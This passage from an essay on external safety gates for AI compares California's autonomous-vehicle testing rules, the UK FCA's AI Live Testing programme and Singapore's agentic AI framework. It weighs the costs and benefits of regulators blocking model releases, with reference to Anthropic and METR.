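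In California, a company must complete 50,000 test miles for each level of driverless permission, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Fifty thousand miles is very few for estimating a crash rate. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car as safe as a human driver has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car ten times as dangerous has a 15% chance. The mileage can expose a very bad system, but most of the evidence that a car is safe enough has to come from the safety case. Covington (2026) describes the new requirements for safety cases, reporting and enforcement as more rigorous, and notes that robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission.

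In October 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The new rules also allow emergency geofencing, an order that keeps vehicles out of an area, as S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets* reports. During a power cut like San Francisco's, officials could use this to clear the streets they need without shutting down the whole service.

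The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs a voluntary service called AI Live Testing that is closer to supervised practice. Firms compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Second Cohort Of AI Live Testing Applications Now Open*. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases: discovery, a check of the firm's testing framework, and testing and evaluation of the AI system. The first group joined in October 2025, and the second, which includes Barclays, UBS and Experian, began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

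Firms that volunteer and win a place are probably better prepared than average. The regulator can learn from the programme how careful firms test AI, but it will learn much less about careless ones. A bank can also deploy an AI system without joining the programme.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives advice instead. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do, make named people accountable for it, and widen its use gradually. An organisation might begin with experienced users, a few approved tools and low-risk internal systems. The advice is voluntary, and the retailer could follow all of it immediately without seeking permission.

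### The case for outside gates and the objections

A retailer has a good reason to be careful with its refund agent because it loses the money if a customer tricks the agent. When someone uses a language model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer, while the developer bears the cost of delaying a release. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the commercially costly steps Anthropic took for safety. A company under more financial pressure might not take that step, but an outside regulator doesn't lose sales by waiting.

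Anthropic supports giving government the power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It is less clear how much power the company would accept. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that a draft bill from Anthropic would set an extremely high bar for blocking a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

Outside gates also cost money. Ten trucks driving 500 miles a day would need 100 days to complete California's 500,000 miles, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. Delay can also cause harm. Glasswing's partners found more than 1,200 serious flaws a week, so withholding the model from them for a month might have delayed the discovery of about 5,000. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, though, and early general access would also have helped attackers. A regulator can reduce the harm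 from delay by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did.

Access to information is a harder problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind them. METR also had no power to stop anything. The Commerce Department had that power in June and, if Anthropic's account is right, used it on the basis of one narrow demonstration. A regulator would need METR's access, the power to act on what it found, and staff able to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found difficult to read.

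California can write one mileage rule because every car does the same job. No equivalent unit exists for a general-purpose model, and a million safe birthday messages don't show whether it could be used in an attack on a hospital. An outside body could more easily assess one specific use, such as a bank's fraud checker or the retailer's refund agent, because it can define the cases, errors and stop conditions for that use. For the model itself, periodic checks of the developer's controls would also cover internal use, which a permit for public release would miss.
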